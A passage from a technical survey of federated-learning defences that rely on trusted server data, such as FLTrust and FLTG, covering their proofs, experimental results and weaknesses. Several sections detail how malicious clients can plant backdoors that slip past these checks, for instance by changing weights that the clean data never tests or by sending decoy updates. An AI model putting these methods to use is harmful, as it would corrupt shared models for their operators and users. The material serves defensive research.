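Karimireddy and colleagues proved that accumulation is a general weakness of rules that ignore earlier rounds. The attackers send small perturbations that look like ordinary gradient noise in any one round but add up over time. The theorem covers any rule that gives the same result when the clients' identities are shuffled in each round. For every such rule, given enough malicious clients, there is a simple bowl-shaped training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant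 times

$$\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where μ measures how sharply the bowl curves. Longer training does not remove this error.

The theorem assumes the server has only the clients' gradients, so it does not apply directly when the server also has clean data. But anchored clipping and FLTrust are still vulnerable, because they also process each round separately and $g_0$ is noisy enough to hide a small, steady push. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its gradients, which smooths out the noise in honest clients' gradients and makes a persistent push easier to detect. This works best when the same clients return round after round, so it suits a group of hospitals better than millions of phones.

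### FLTrust's theorem for a whole training run

Cao and colleagues offer a guarantee for the whole run. Their Theorem 1 states that, for an arbitrary number of malicious clients, the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible model stays within a bound. It makes these main assumptions:

- The expected loss $F$ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount μ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$.
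- Gradient noise does not have very heavy tails.
- The clients' data and the anchor set $D_0$ are independent samples from the same distribution.
- Each participant takes one local training step per round.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the theorem then gives

$$\|w_t - w^*\| \ \le\ (1-\rho)^t\,\|w_0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\,\alpha\,\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

where $w^*$ is the best model and

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\,\alpha\,\Delta_2 + 2\,\alpha L\right)$$

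The first term is what remains of the starting distance, and it should shrink each round. The second is a permanent error that arises because the anchor set is only a sample. $\Delta_1$ measures the sampling error in $g_0$ at the best model, and $\Delta_2$ measures how fast that error grows with distance from that model.

The first term shrinks only if ρ is positive, which never happens under the proof's own settings. The proof fixes the learning rate at $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, so $2\alpha L = \mu/L$. The sum of $\sqrt{1 - \mu^2/(4L^2)}$ and $\mu/L$ is always greater than 1 because μ cannot exceed $L$. If $\mu/L = 0.1$, for example, the sum is about 1.099, so the bound grows by roughly 10% per round even without $\Delta_2$. Changing α does not help, because the proof allows for an error of up to twice the true gradient even when $g_0$ is perfectly accurate, and this outweighs any progress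 the gradient can make.

The problem affects the method as well as the proof, as a small example shows. Let $F(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$, with its minimum at zero, and suppose the server computes the gradient exactly, so that $g_0 = -w$. Suppose also that every client is malicious and that they all send updates in the same direction, almost at right angles to $g_0$. Their trust scores are tiny, but the weights still add up to 1, so the merged update has the full length $\|w\|$. A step of length $\alpha\,\|w\|$ in that direction increases the model's distance from the minimum from $\|w\|$ to nearly $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}\,\|w\|$. At $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the proof's value for this $F$, the distance grows by almost 12% per round.

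In this example, the model approaches the minimum only if the merged update's cosine with $g_0$ exceeds $\alpha/2$. A server could enforce this condition, but FLTrust does not. The theorem as stated therefore does not support convergence under an arbitrary number of attackers, although the cap on how far the model moves each round still holds.

Even a corrected proof with the same error term would say little about deep networks. For a model with $d$ parameters,

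$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1 \sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d \ln 6 + \ln(3/\delta)}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the scale of the noise in a single example's gradient along any one direction. Since $d$ is usually enormous, $\Delta_1$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. With a million parameters and 100 clean examples, it is about $190\,\sigma_1$, and the confidence term $\ln(3/\delta)$ makes almost no difference. To bring $\Delta_1$ down to $\sigma_1$, the server would need about 3.6 million clean examples.

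The size of $\Delta_1$ comes mainly from sampling error in $g_0$, not from loose mathematics. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, that error would be about $100\,\sigma_1$, just over half of $\Delta_1$. If most of the noise is in a few directions, the formula overestimates the error by more. The supporting lemmas also require $\Delta_1 \le \sigma_1^2/\gamma_1$, where $\gamma_1$ describes the tails of the noise, but the theorem's statement omits this condition. At $\Delta_1 = 190\,\sigma_1$, $\sigma_1$ must be at least 190 times $\gamma_1$.

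The other assumptions fit deep learning poorly as well. A neural network's loss has many minima, and swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function they compute, so there is no single $w^*$ to measure from. The theorem also assumes that $g_0$ is computed on the whole anchor set, while the experiments used random batches. Many of those experiments also used unevenly divided data, which the third assumption rules out.

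Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, reviewed the proofs for earlier methods that use clean server data, including Zeno++ and the rejection of distant gradients, and found that the methods' error also grows as $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. This is not significantly better than training on the clean data alone, so the proofs do not explain why the clients' updates helped as much as they did in FLTrust's experiment with 100 clean digits.

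Zhao and Wan proposed a method that uses clean data more sparingly. The server looks for the few directions in which the clients' gradients vary suspiciously, and uses clean data to estimate the true gradient only in those directions. In the other directions, it averages the clients' gradients after removing suspect ones. This improves the dependence on $d$, but the clean data must be secret. If attackers knew it, they could create false gradients that were a mirror image of the honest ones, and the clean data would fit both groups equally well.

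A useful guarantee against a malicious majority still requires some clean data. Without it, attackers can submit a group of gradients that looks as consistent as the honest group, and the server cannot tell which to trust. Later work has also adopted FLTrust's form of guarantee despite its weaknesses. *VFEFL* (2025), which combines a clean root dataset with encryption, states a similar theorem for any number of malicious clients and also assumes strong convexity.

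### Directions the clean data does not test

A guarantee that the model stays close to the best model, $w^*$, would not rule out backdoors, because a model can be very close to $w^*$ and still behave differently on a few inputs. For example, a simple image classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of pixel values, so the gradient for each weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. If 25 pixels in one corner are black, with value 0, in every clean image, then the entries of $g_0$ for those pixels' weights are zero, and so are the matching entries in honest updates.

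An attacker could raise each of those 25 weights by 0.1 for one class. This change has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.5$, the attacker's allowance for one round in the earlier example. Scores on clean images stay exactly the same. On an image with a white square in that corner, where the pixels have value 1, the class gains 2.5 points, which multiplies its odds against any other class by about 12. Honest training doesn't change those weights unless it routinely shrinks all weights, so the attacker's changes could accumulate without being corrected.

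For more general models, *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) gives conditions under which a small weight change is enough to plant a backdoor. One is that the trigger uses features that hardly vary in the clean data, such as a blank corner or a rare word. Mathematically, the gradient for the backdoor should lie near the direction in which the clean loss curves least, so the weights can move a long way before clean accuracy suffers.

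FLTrust offers some resistance because a change confined to the corner weights is at right angles to $g_0$ and so gets a trust score of zero. But an update whose cosine similarity with $g_0$ is 0.5 has a component at right angles to $g_0$ that is $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$, or 87%, of its length. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.9, that component is 44% of the update's length.

The server cannot simply remove or penalise the sideways part, because honest updates have one too. When an honest update has a cosine of 0.1 with the anchor, the part at right angles to the anchor is 99.5% as long as the whole update. Most of that part may be noise, but it also includes whatever the model can learn from the clients' data but not from 100 clean examples. Stricter tests reduce the sideways part an update can have, but they don't eliminate it. The rejection rule of Cao and Lai, at the settings described earlier,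 lets an accepted gradient have a sideways part up to 27% as long as $g_0$.

A deep network uses the same weights for many inputs, so clean data gives some indirect information about inputs that contain the trigger. Honest training may therefore weaken a backdoor by accident. If the trigger is semantic, such as a green car, the anchor set could even contain correctly labelled examples. But if one image in a thousand shows a green car, an anchor set of 100 images has about a 90% chance of containing none.

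### Why a small weight change can alter a prediction

Some changes are too small to flip a prediction. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive a threshold from the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest of the others. If $K$ is the fastest rate at which the scores for an input can change as the weights change, then any weight change that flips the prediction must satisfy

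$$\|\Delta w\| \ \ge\ \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

For changes to the last layer of a network, $K$ is the length of the feature vector entering that layer. If the feature vector has length 10 and the margin is 4, the threshold is about 0.28. The threshold is exact in this linear case, so a change of about 0.28 is enough to erase the margin.

The smallest such change acts only along that input's feature vector. An input whose feature vector is at right angles to it keeps all its scores. If another input's feature vector has the same length and a cosine of 0.1 with it, that input's margin between the same two classes falls by only 0.4. This leaves rare inputs exposed, because a change aimed at unusual features can leave the scores of common inputs almost unchanged.

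Evans and Tanner demonstrated a related effect by producing networks that were accurate at full precision but showed a hidden backdoor after compression. Compression drops the weakest components of a weight matrix, which changes an input's scores only if the input's features overlap with those components. This is weaker evidence about federated attacks, because someone had already prepared those networks to change behaviour, while a malicious client has to start from a model it does not control.

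In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) prove that, under mild conditions, a model with adversarial examples is also vulnerable to backdoors. Adversarial examples are inputs with a tiny alteration that makes a model misclassify them. The weight change needed to insert a backdoor is at most a constant times the size of this alteration, and the constant depends on the model and the inputs.

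The reason is easiest to see in a network's first layer, with weight matrix $W$. Altering an input $x$ by $\varepsilon$ changes the layer's output by $W\varepsilon$. Changing the weights by $\Delta W$ has the same effect on the output for the original input if $\Delta W\,x = W\varepsilon$. The smallest such $\Delta W$ has length $\|W\varepsilon\|/\|x\|$, so the weight change is small if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $x$. Preventing every adversarial example is an unsolved problem, so an operator cannot expect to rule out small backdoors by first building a model without adversarial examples.

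Wang and colleagues also prove that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, though ordinary backdoors may be much easier to find. Their other result on detection is that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find backdoors in extremely rare regions of the input space. An anchor update is a gradient computed on a small sample, so it will usually miss such regions.

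*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) reports successful backdoors in several applications with a very small average relative change in the weights. However, the experiments limited how far each weight could move, and many small changes can add up to a large Euclidean distance. For example, changing each of a million weights by 0.001 moves the model a distance of 1. The result therefore does not show that the same backdoors would fit under an anchored limit.

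To set the limit below the threshold of Evans and Tanner, an operator would need to know the margins on triggered inputs, which the server has never seen. A limit that tight would also defeat the purpose of training, because an honest client with an unusual vocabulary is supposed to send an update long enough to change the model's predictions on unusual words. If the limit allows this, a malicious client can send an update of the same length that teaches the model the wrong predictions for those words.

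### Guarantees about predictions

In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) note that robust methods can bound the change in a model's parameters but cannot guarantee its predicted labels. (Cao and Gong also co-wrote the FLTrust paper.) To guarantee the labels, they train many separate models, each on a random subset of clients, and take a vote among the models' predictions for each input.

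An attacker can influence only the models whose subsets include a malicious client. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model uses 10 clients, about 18% of the subsets include a malicious client. In the worst case, all of those models' votes switch from the leading label to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 37 percentage points is safe. With 500 models, the method could certify the correct label for 88% of handwritten test digits. The certificate applies to any input with a large enough lead, including one with a trigger, and requires no clean dataset. But each client must take part in about five training runs on average, and each model learns from only ten clients' data.

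*CRFL* (2021) certifies the predictions of a single model instead. During training, the server clips the model's weights and adds random noise to them. Predictions come from a smoothed model that averages out the effect of such noise. The certificate covers a limited amount of tampering with the clients' training data, and the proof relies on assumptions about how quickly the loss gradient changes with the data. In the proof, clipping keeps the weights within a known distance, and the noise allows that distance to be converted into a guarantee about predictions.

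## What the trusted data must be like

With anchored methods, the operator doesn't have to guess a threshold but must supply suitable data. The anchor set must be clean, large enough and reasonably similar to the clients' data, and the server must train on it in the same way the clients train on theirs. Some of these conditions can go unmet with no visible effect until an attack begins.

### Clean data

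Poisoned examples in the anchor set change both the length and the direction of $g_0$. Suppose an insider adds 5 triggered, mislabelled images to 95 clean ones, and the server takes one step on all 100. Then

$$g_0 = 0.95\,u + 0.05\,v$$

where $u$ is the average step for the clean images and $v$ the average step for the triggered ones. Early in training $u$ might have length 1 and $v$ length 10, because the model does not yet give the attacker's label to any triggered image. If the two are at right angles, $g_0$ has length 1.07 and a cosine of 0.89 with $u$ and 0.47 with $v$. Later, when $u$ has shrunk to 0.2 and $v$ has not changed, $g_0$ has length 0.53, almost three times what the clean images alone would give. Its cosine is now 0.36 with $u$ and 0.93 with $v$, so FLTrust would give a malicious update along $v$ more than twice the trust score of an honest update along $u$.

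In FLTrust, an attacker cannot plant the backdoor by poisoning the anchor set alone, because the server leaves $g_0$ out of the average. The attacker also needs a client that sends the matching update. Cao and Lai's rule lacks this protection because its average includes $g_0$.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned anchor set, which could result from collecting data from the internet or from an insider attack. They tested FLTrust only with clean sets. They recommend that the company's employees create and label the examples, which is affordable for a set of 100. As future work, they suggest dividing the anchor set into subsets with different levels of trust and giving the more trusted subsets more influence.

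### How many examples

To find out how large the trusted set must be, Cao and colleagues tested sizes from 50 to 500 handwritten digits, with data divided unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. With 100 digits, error rates under attack were close to those of FedAvg without an attack, and the backdoor's success rate was close to 0. Larger sets improved both figures only slightly.

A short calculation helps to explain why the benefit levels off. The server drew a batch of 32 examples in each round. If the anchor set is itself a random sample of $N$ examples, the expected squared error of the batch gradient is $\sigma^2/b$, whatever the value of $N$ (ignoring the slight influence of the anchor set on the model). Here $\sigma^2$ is again the variance of the gradient on a single example and $b$ the batch size. The error has two parts:

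$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The term $\sigma^2/N$ comes from the choice of anchor set and persists from round to round, while the rest comes from the choice of batch and tends to average out. At $b = 32$, the persistent part is 64% of the total for an anchor set of 50 examples, 32% for 100 and about 6% for 500. A larger anchor set therefore doesn't make any single round more accurate unless the server also uses larger batches, in which case its batch size no longer matches the clients'.

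A random set of 100 examples almost certainly includes all ten digits, but it may be too small for a task with more classes. With 100 equally common classes, it would miss about 37 of them, and a set of 500 would still have about a 50% chance of missing at least one. The number of examples per class is therefore a better guide than the total to whether the set is large enough.

### A biased anchor set

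The experiments above drew the anchor set at random from the same collection as the clients' data, which few operators could do. Cao and colleagues also tested biased sets of 100 examples, with a chosen share from one class and the rest split evenly among the others. The table gives the error rate in per cent, first without an attack and then under the most damaging of five attacks. In the "unbiased" column, the set followed the overall distribution.

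| Dataset | Unbiased | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, evenly divided clients | 4 / 4 | 4 / 8 | 5 / 89 | 5 / 90 | 34 / 90 |
| Digits, uneven clients | 5 / 6 | 6 / 8 | 8 / 13 | 11 / 90 | 80 / 90 |
| Fashion images | 11 / 14 | 12 / 16 | 15 / 90 | 16 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 / 20 | 18 / 27 | 21 / 68 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| Phone motion sensors | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 9 | 7 / 48 | 48 / 48 |
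| Tissue images | 10 / 14 | 11 / 15 | 13 / 89 | 13 / 89 | 89 / 89 |

A moderate bias toward one class in the trusted set did little harm. When 40% of the set came from one class, the worst error rate under attack rose by at most 7 percentage points. At 60%, at least one attack raised the error rate to 68% or more on four of the six datasets.

At 80%, five of the six models still had error rates within 6 points of their unbiased values when there was no attack, but every model became nearly useless under at least one attack. An operator who tests a biased anchor set only with honest clients could easily conclude that it works.

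Wen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *FLTG*, reran FLTrust on evenly divided digits and also found that it failed with heavily biased anchor sets, but under different attacks. When 80% of the anchor set came from one class, an attack designed against Krum, another defence, gave an error rate of 89% in the original experiment and 6% in the rerun. When 60% did, the attack designed against FLTrust gave 12% in the original and 90% in the rerun. The point of failure seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the bias.

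They disagree even more about backdoors. At 60% and 80% bias, Cao and colleagues measured attack success rates of 0% and 1%, while Wen and colleagues report 90.2% in both cases, with the model's ordinary accuracy still at about 95%. The share of test digits other than 0, the attacker's target in the original experiment, is also 90.2%. If the rerun used the same target, the backdoor may have worked on every digit it could change. Neither paper explains the difference, so an operator should not count on FLTrust to stop backdoors when the anchor set is this biased.

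### Choosing a second reference

FLTG is an attempt by Wen and colleagues to make the weights depend less on the anchor set. The server discards every update whose cosine with $g_0$ is not positive, as FLTrust does. From the remaining updates it picks the one that agrees least with the previous round's merged update and uses it as a reference, $g_{\text{ref}}$. Each remaining update then gets the weight

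$$1 - \cos(g_{\text{ref}},\, g_i)$$

and the server rescales it to length $\|g_0\|$ before averaging. The reference itself gets a weight of 0, and updates similar to it get low weights. (In the first round there is no earlier update, so the server uses FLTrust's trust scores.)

In the earlier example with eight honest clients and two malicious ones, FLTrust gave the attackers 43% of the weight. If FLTG selected an honest update as the reference, and the other nine updates each had a cosine of 0.1 with it, those nine would get equal weights and the attackers would have 22% of the total. If it selected a malicious update and the other malicious one was identical, both malicious updates would get zero weight.

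When the anchor set contained only one class and there was no attack, this raised accuracy on the digits to 92%, compared with 35% for FLTrust. With 80% of the set from one class, FLTG had an accuracy of 94% under the attack designed against FLTrust, and the backdoor's success rate was about 5%. With only one class, however, its accuracy was no higher than 13% under any of the five attacks. The anchor update still determines which updates pass the first test and how long they may be.

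Attackers could also manipulate the choice of reference. A malicious client could send a decoy update that barely passes the first test and disagrees strongly with the previous merged update, so that it becomes the reference. Other malicious updates could then point almost directly away from the decoy and get weights close to 2, while honest updates at right angles to it would get about 1.

An honest client with unusual data may also contribute nothing in a round, because the update that differs most from the previous merged update is used only as the reference. This is strange for a method meant to cope with non-IID data, although the effect on the whole model may be small if many other clients hold similar examples.

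### Uneven clients

Even a representative anchor set would not resemble every client's data. If a phone holds only pictures of ships, its examples all push the model in a similar direction, so its honest update may be longer than $g_0$ and have low cosine similarity to it. The limit and the trust score would then both reduce the update's contribution.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. (This is a different Zhang from the one whose method clips long updates to the minimum norm.) Without attackers, accuracy was 81.5% on evenly divided data and 74.0% on very uneven data (a Dirichlet α of 0.1). When 10% of the clients sent random noise, accuracy fell by about 5 points to 76.1% on the even data, and by about 22 points to 51.7% on the uneven data.

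Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the difference between the anchor set and the clients' data, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. They divided the images into 101 shares and gave one to the holder of the anchor set, so the parameter that made the clients' data uneven also biased the anchor set. Krum, which uses no clean data, fell about as much, from 74.8% to 50.8% on the very uneven data. Differences among honest clients could therefore explain much of the loss.

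The result is also hard to reconcile with FLTrust's formula. In a model with millions of parameters, random noise has a cosine of almost exactly zero with $g_0$, so it should get almost no weight. The noise could affect the combined update much only if the honest updates had cosines nearly as small, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the scores.

Their example of an anchor set at α = 0.1 contained 382 images, 79% of them from one class. That is close to the 80% bias at which the CIFAR-10 model of Cao and colleagues failed even without an attack, but the accuracy here was 74%. The larger set may explain the difference, since it contained about 80 images from the other nine classes, while the set used by Cao and colleagues contained only 20. The two experiments also used different models and training settings, so this is only a plausible explanation.

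### Matching the clients' training

The limit is also wrong if the server trains differently from the clients. Doubling the server's learning rate doubles the length of a one-step anchor update. Over several steps, the update's length grows in proportion to the number of steps if successive gradients point the same way, but only with the square root of that number if they are mostly independent noise. A server that takes 5 steps while the clients take 20 would therefore get an update roughly a quarter to half as long as theirs.

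In anchored clipping, such a mismatch is equivalent to choosing a different multiple $c$. In FLTrust, it acts like changing the server's learning rate. Training becomes slower or less stable, but the clients' relative weights change only if the mismatch also changes the direction of $g_0$.

These effects follow from the formulas, and a careful operator can avoid most of them by running identical code, but real devices may make this difficult. A slow phone might finish only half its steps before the deadline, and normalisation would then scale up its short update to full length.

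### When the anchor update becomes too short

As the model gets better at the anchor examples, $g_0$ should shrink. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient for one example is roughly proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 on every anchor example, $g_0$ becomes about ten times shorter. Sampling noise does not prevent this, because the gradients of all the examples shrink together.

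When the anchor update $g_0$ shrinks, every permitted update shrinks with it, including updates from clients whose data the model still handles badly. In FLTrust the merged update can never be longer than $g_0$, so training could nearly stop while those clients still have much to contribute. This is a deduction from the method, not a measurement. Zhang and colleagues observed that late in training, client updates diverged less, which they attributed partly to shorter updates, but they did not report the length of the anchor update separately.

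The extreme case is an anchor set containing only one class. A model that gives every input that label fits the set perfectly, so the anchor update $g_0$ is almost zero and the model cannot easily recover. The biased set of Cao and colleagues favoured class 1, and on the digits several attacks produced an error rate of 89%, the same as a model would get by calling every digit a 1. The short anchor update cannot fully explain this, because FLTG uses the same length and still reached 92% accuracy without an attack. FLTrust's trust scores probably have to pull the model towards the favoured class first.

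The problem may be minor if the anchor set is representative. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust's training error on the unevenly divided digits fell as quickly as FedAvg's, with no sign of an early halt. FLTrust also does not train directly on the anchor set, so the model fits those examples mainly by learning the task. The model is more likely to memorise them if a method includes $g_0$ in the average.

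The opposite can happen if clients memorise their own data. Their updates then become short while the anchor update stays long, so the limit allows an attacker to send larger updates than honest clients need. An operator could periodically replace some anchor examples to prevent memorisation on the server's side. Setting a minimum value for the limit would keep training going, but choosing that value raises the same difficulty as choosing a fixed threshold.

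### Company data and trusted clients

A company can often produce the anchor set itself. Cao and colleagues cite Google, whose employees typed on its phone keyboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction, and suggest paying people to label digits. Employees are easier to vet than anonymous clients, but their typing may be less representative of the wider public's. In medicine or banking, privacy rules may prevent the operator from holding suitable examples.

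The server could use a few trusted clients instead. *TrustAggFL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) clips every update to the median norm of the trusted clients' updates in that round. The trusted data stays with its owners, and the norms come from real clients that train with the same settings as everyone else. The method uses only the norms of the trusted updates, so it does not check the direction of any update.

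Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients. Five were trusted, and ten of the other 95 tried to plant a backdoor using a pixel pattern. Each round used ten clients, including one to five trusted ones. The attackers doubled the length of their updates. Without a defence, the backdoor reached 100% accuracy within 20 rounds. Fixed limits on update length did not stop it either. A limit of 5 damaged ordinary accuracy, and a limit of 50 had almost no effect.

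One to four trusted clients per round only delayed the backdoor, while five almost eliminated it. Chen and colleagues argue that the median of five represents the whole population better. But the extra trusted clients also took places that attackers might have filled. In a round of ten, going from one trusted client to five lowers the expected number of attackers from 0.95 to 0.53 and raises the share of rounds without any attacker from about 35% to 57%. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of a more accurate limit.

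Backdoors scaled by 5 or 10 were easier to stop than those scaled by 2, and three or four trusted clients were often enough to stop these larger ones. The defence did worse when 20% or 30% of the clients were malicious. Chen and colleagues consider so many coordinated attackers unlikely in practice, which may be reasonable for a consortium of known institutions but less so for a service where anyone can create accounts.

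The number of trusted clients also matters if an attacker compromises one of them. A single trusted client sets the limit for everybody, whereas the median of five clients' norms stays within the range of the honest norms even if two of the clients are malicious.

### An outside auditor

In FL-OA, another organisation, the auditor, holds the anchor set. The main server forwards every client's update to the auditor, which trains on its own clean data to compute $g_0$. The auditor then returns a trust score and a rescaled version of each update, and the main server averages the rescaled updates. Zhang and colleagues argue that the operator therefore needs no clean data of its own. The operator still needs an honest partner with data for exactly the same task.

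The auditor compares only part of each update with $g_0$. It ranks the weights by how far they moved and by how much that movement differs from the median across clients, and keeps the top 30%. FL-OA also changes how both clients and auditor train so that honest updates become more alike. Each local step combines the ordinary gradient with one measured after a small step that increases the loss, and a correction term counteracts the client's drift from the shared model.

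With very uneven data and half the clients sending noise, FL-OA reached 39.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, compared with 11.5% for FLTrust. Having an outside auditor accounts for less than half of that advantage. FL-OA's accuracy fell to 29.3% without the two changes to local training, and to 35.6% when the auditor compared all the weights. Zhang and colleagues caution that the improved training makes it misleading to compare defences directly by accuracy.

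They also say that excluding very unusual clients made FL-OA more accurate than plain averaging on the most uneven data. Their table of test accuracies without attackers does not support this. FL-OA reached 79.45% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.58% for the same training with a plain average, and was also slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100. The auditor may therefore exclude some honest clients without any gain in accuracy.

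Privacy is a larger concern, because the auditor receives each client's update in readable form and updates can reveal the data behind them. Clients therefore have to trust two companies with their updates instead of one.

### A public anchor set

Somebody still has to provide the anchor update when there is no server. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) adapts FLTrust for a group of equal participants, such as banks that want to train a fraud detector together. Every participant rotates and rescales its own update relative to $g_0$. To do this, each one needs to know the direction of $g_0$, so a malicious participant can design its update around it.

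Knowing $g_0$ helps an attacker because trust scores increase with similarity to it. Suppose nine honest clients each have a cosine of 0.1 with $g_0$, and one attacker sends an update made of equal parts $g_0$ and a backdoor direction orthogonal to it. The attacker's cosine is 0.71, so its share of the weight is $0.71/(0.9 + 0.71)$, or 44%. The model then moves by $0.31\,\|g_0\|$ in the backdoor direction. If all ten clients had equal weight, an update of the same length pointing entirely in the backdoor direction would move the model by only $0.1\,\|g_0\|$.

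Keeping the anchor set secret makes this harder but may not prevent it, because an attacker with similar clean data can train on that data to estimate $g_0$ roughly. Cao and colleagues therefore gave the attacker in their strongest test full knowledge of $g_0$. With an unbiased anchor set and 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error rates stayed close to normal. However, that attack was designed to reduce overall accuracy, not to hide a backdoor in directions the anchor set does not test.

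### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. It can work by adding random numbers that cancel out. In a simple version, two clients agree on a long random vector $r$. One sends $g_1 + r$ and the other sends $g_2 - r$, so each message looks random but their sum is $g_1 + g_2$. With many clients, every pair can do the same.

The server cannot clip individual updates or calculate trust scores if it sees only the sum of the updates. It could tell clients the limit and ask them to shrink their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the request. Franzese and colleagues note that standard secure aggregation provides no robust way to merge updates.

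Their solution replaces the server with a randomly chosen committee of participants. Each client splits its update into shares, which reveal nothing unless enough committee members combine them, and sends one share to each member. The client then has to use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the update has the right form without revealing it. The committee calculates the merged update from the shares, and its members learn only the result.

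The proof can take fairly little computation because of how Franzese and colleagues rearranged FLTrust. Each client rotates its update so that $g_0$ lies along the first axis, and scales it to length 1. The first entry is then the cosine with $g_0$. The committee checks that the squared entries add up to 1, which enforces FLTrust's normalisation, and that the first entry is not negative, which excludes updates that point against $g_0$.

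The client does not have to prove that it rotated and scaled its update correctly. Any vector that passes the checks is the correct result for some original update that a malicious client could have chosen anyway, so a false calculation gives it no additional power. Anchored clipping would need a different check, because the hidden length could be anything up to the limit.

FLTrust needs a larger committee than simpler rules in this system because the committee must multiply hidden updates by hidden trust scores. This requires more than two thirds of the committee to be honest, rather than a simple majority. In the experiments of Franzese and colleagues, FLTrust needed 121 members, compared with 46 for two other methods. To tolerate the loss of 10% of honest members during a round, it needed 218.

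The fastest of the three methods sends only the signs of differences between models. With 1,000 participants and a model of 100,000 weights, it took about 46 seconds of processor time per round to merge the updates. It was about six times as fast as FLTrust, but FLTrust needed fewer rounds and reached a higher accuracy in the tests. The largest models in the study had a million weights.

A smaller organisation might prefer to split the work between two servers, as the framework that calculates norms on encrypted updates does. This avoids a large committee, but clients must trust the two servers not to combine the data they hold.

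## Attacks it has been shown to stop

Most of the evidence that an anchor update can protect training comes from Cao and colleagues' experiments on FLTrust. With a representative anchor set, FLTrust's error rate under attack was at most four percentage points above that of FedAvg without attackers. Later tests with untargeted attacks gave more mixed results.

### The original experiments

The tests used six datasets, counting the handwritten digits (MNIST) twice because they were divided among clients both evenly and unevenly. Both versions of MNIST, the fashion images and CIFAR-10 had 100 clients each. The tissue images had 40, and the motion-sensor data had 30, one for each person whose phone supplied data. In every test, 20% of the clients were malicious, all clients took part in every round, and training lasted between 1,000 and 2,500 rounds. The anchor set was a random sample of 100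 examples from the same data.

Cao and colleagues compared FLTrust with FedAvg and with three defences that use no clean data. In each round, Krum keeps only the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. The median defence takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. Unlike FLTrust, Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of attackers. Cao and colleagues gave both defences the exact number, which was an advantage.

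Four of the five attacks were untargeted. In label flipping, malicious clients relabel 0 as 9, 1 as 8 and so on, and train normally. In the Krum and Trim attacks, the attackers know every honest update and use them to push the merged update backwards. The Krum attack exploits Krum's selection rule. The Trim attack works one weight at a time. If honest clients are raising a weight, the attackers send values at or just below the lowest honest one, which trimming cannot easily separate from honest values. The fourth is an adaptive attack that targets FLTrust.

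The table gives each method's highest error rate, in per cent, under these four attacks.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even | 4 | 16 | 90 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Digits, uneven | 4 | 28 | 91 | 23 | 90 | 6 |
| Fashion images | 10 | 90 | 90 | 34 | 27 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 82 | 20 |
| Motion sensors | 3 | 32 | 22 | 36 | 13 | 5 |
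| Tissue images | 10 | 64 | 95 | 55 | 47 | 13 |

FLTrust had the lowest worst-case error on every dataset. A defence may look strong, though, until someone designs an attack for it. On the digits, Krum's error rate stayed at 10% under every untargeted attack except the Krum attack, which raised it to at least 90%. FLTrust's advantage therefore depends on whether the adaptive attack is as well suited to FLTrust as the Krum attack is to Krum.

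### The backdoor test

The fifth attack, the Scaling attack, is a backdoor that works like model replacement. Each malicious client trains on data that includes triggered, mislabelled examples and multiplies its update by the number of clients. Against FedAvg, the attack success rate was 100% on the uneven digits, fashion images and CIFAR-10, 81% on the motion-sensor data and 20% on the tissue images. Against FLTrust, it was never above 3%.

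The 2% attack success rate that Cao and colleagues measured on FLTrust's CIFAR-10 model may reflect ordinary mistakes. The model misclassified 18% of clean images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 2% of images would get the attacker's label by chance.

FLTrust does well here partly because normalisation cancels the attackers' scaling of their updates. Scaling does not change an update's cosine with $g_0$ either, so it has no effect on the attack. In effect, the experiment tests clients that train on partly poisoned data and submit updates of the permitted length, without trying to shape the backdoor to fit the limit or resemble the anchor update.

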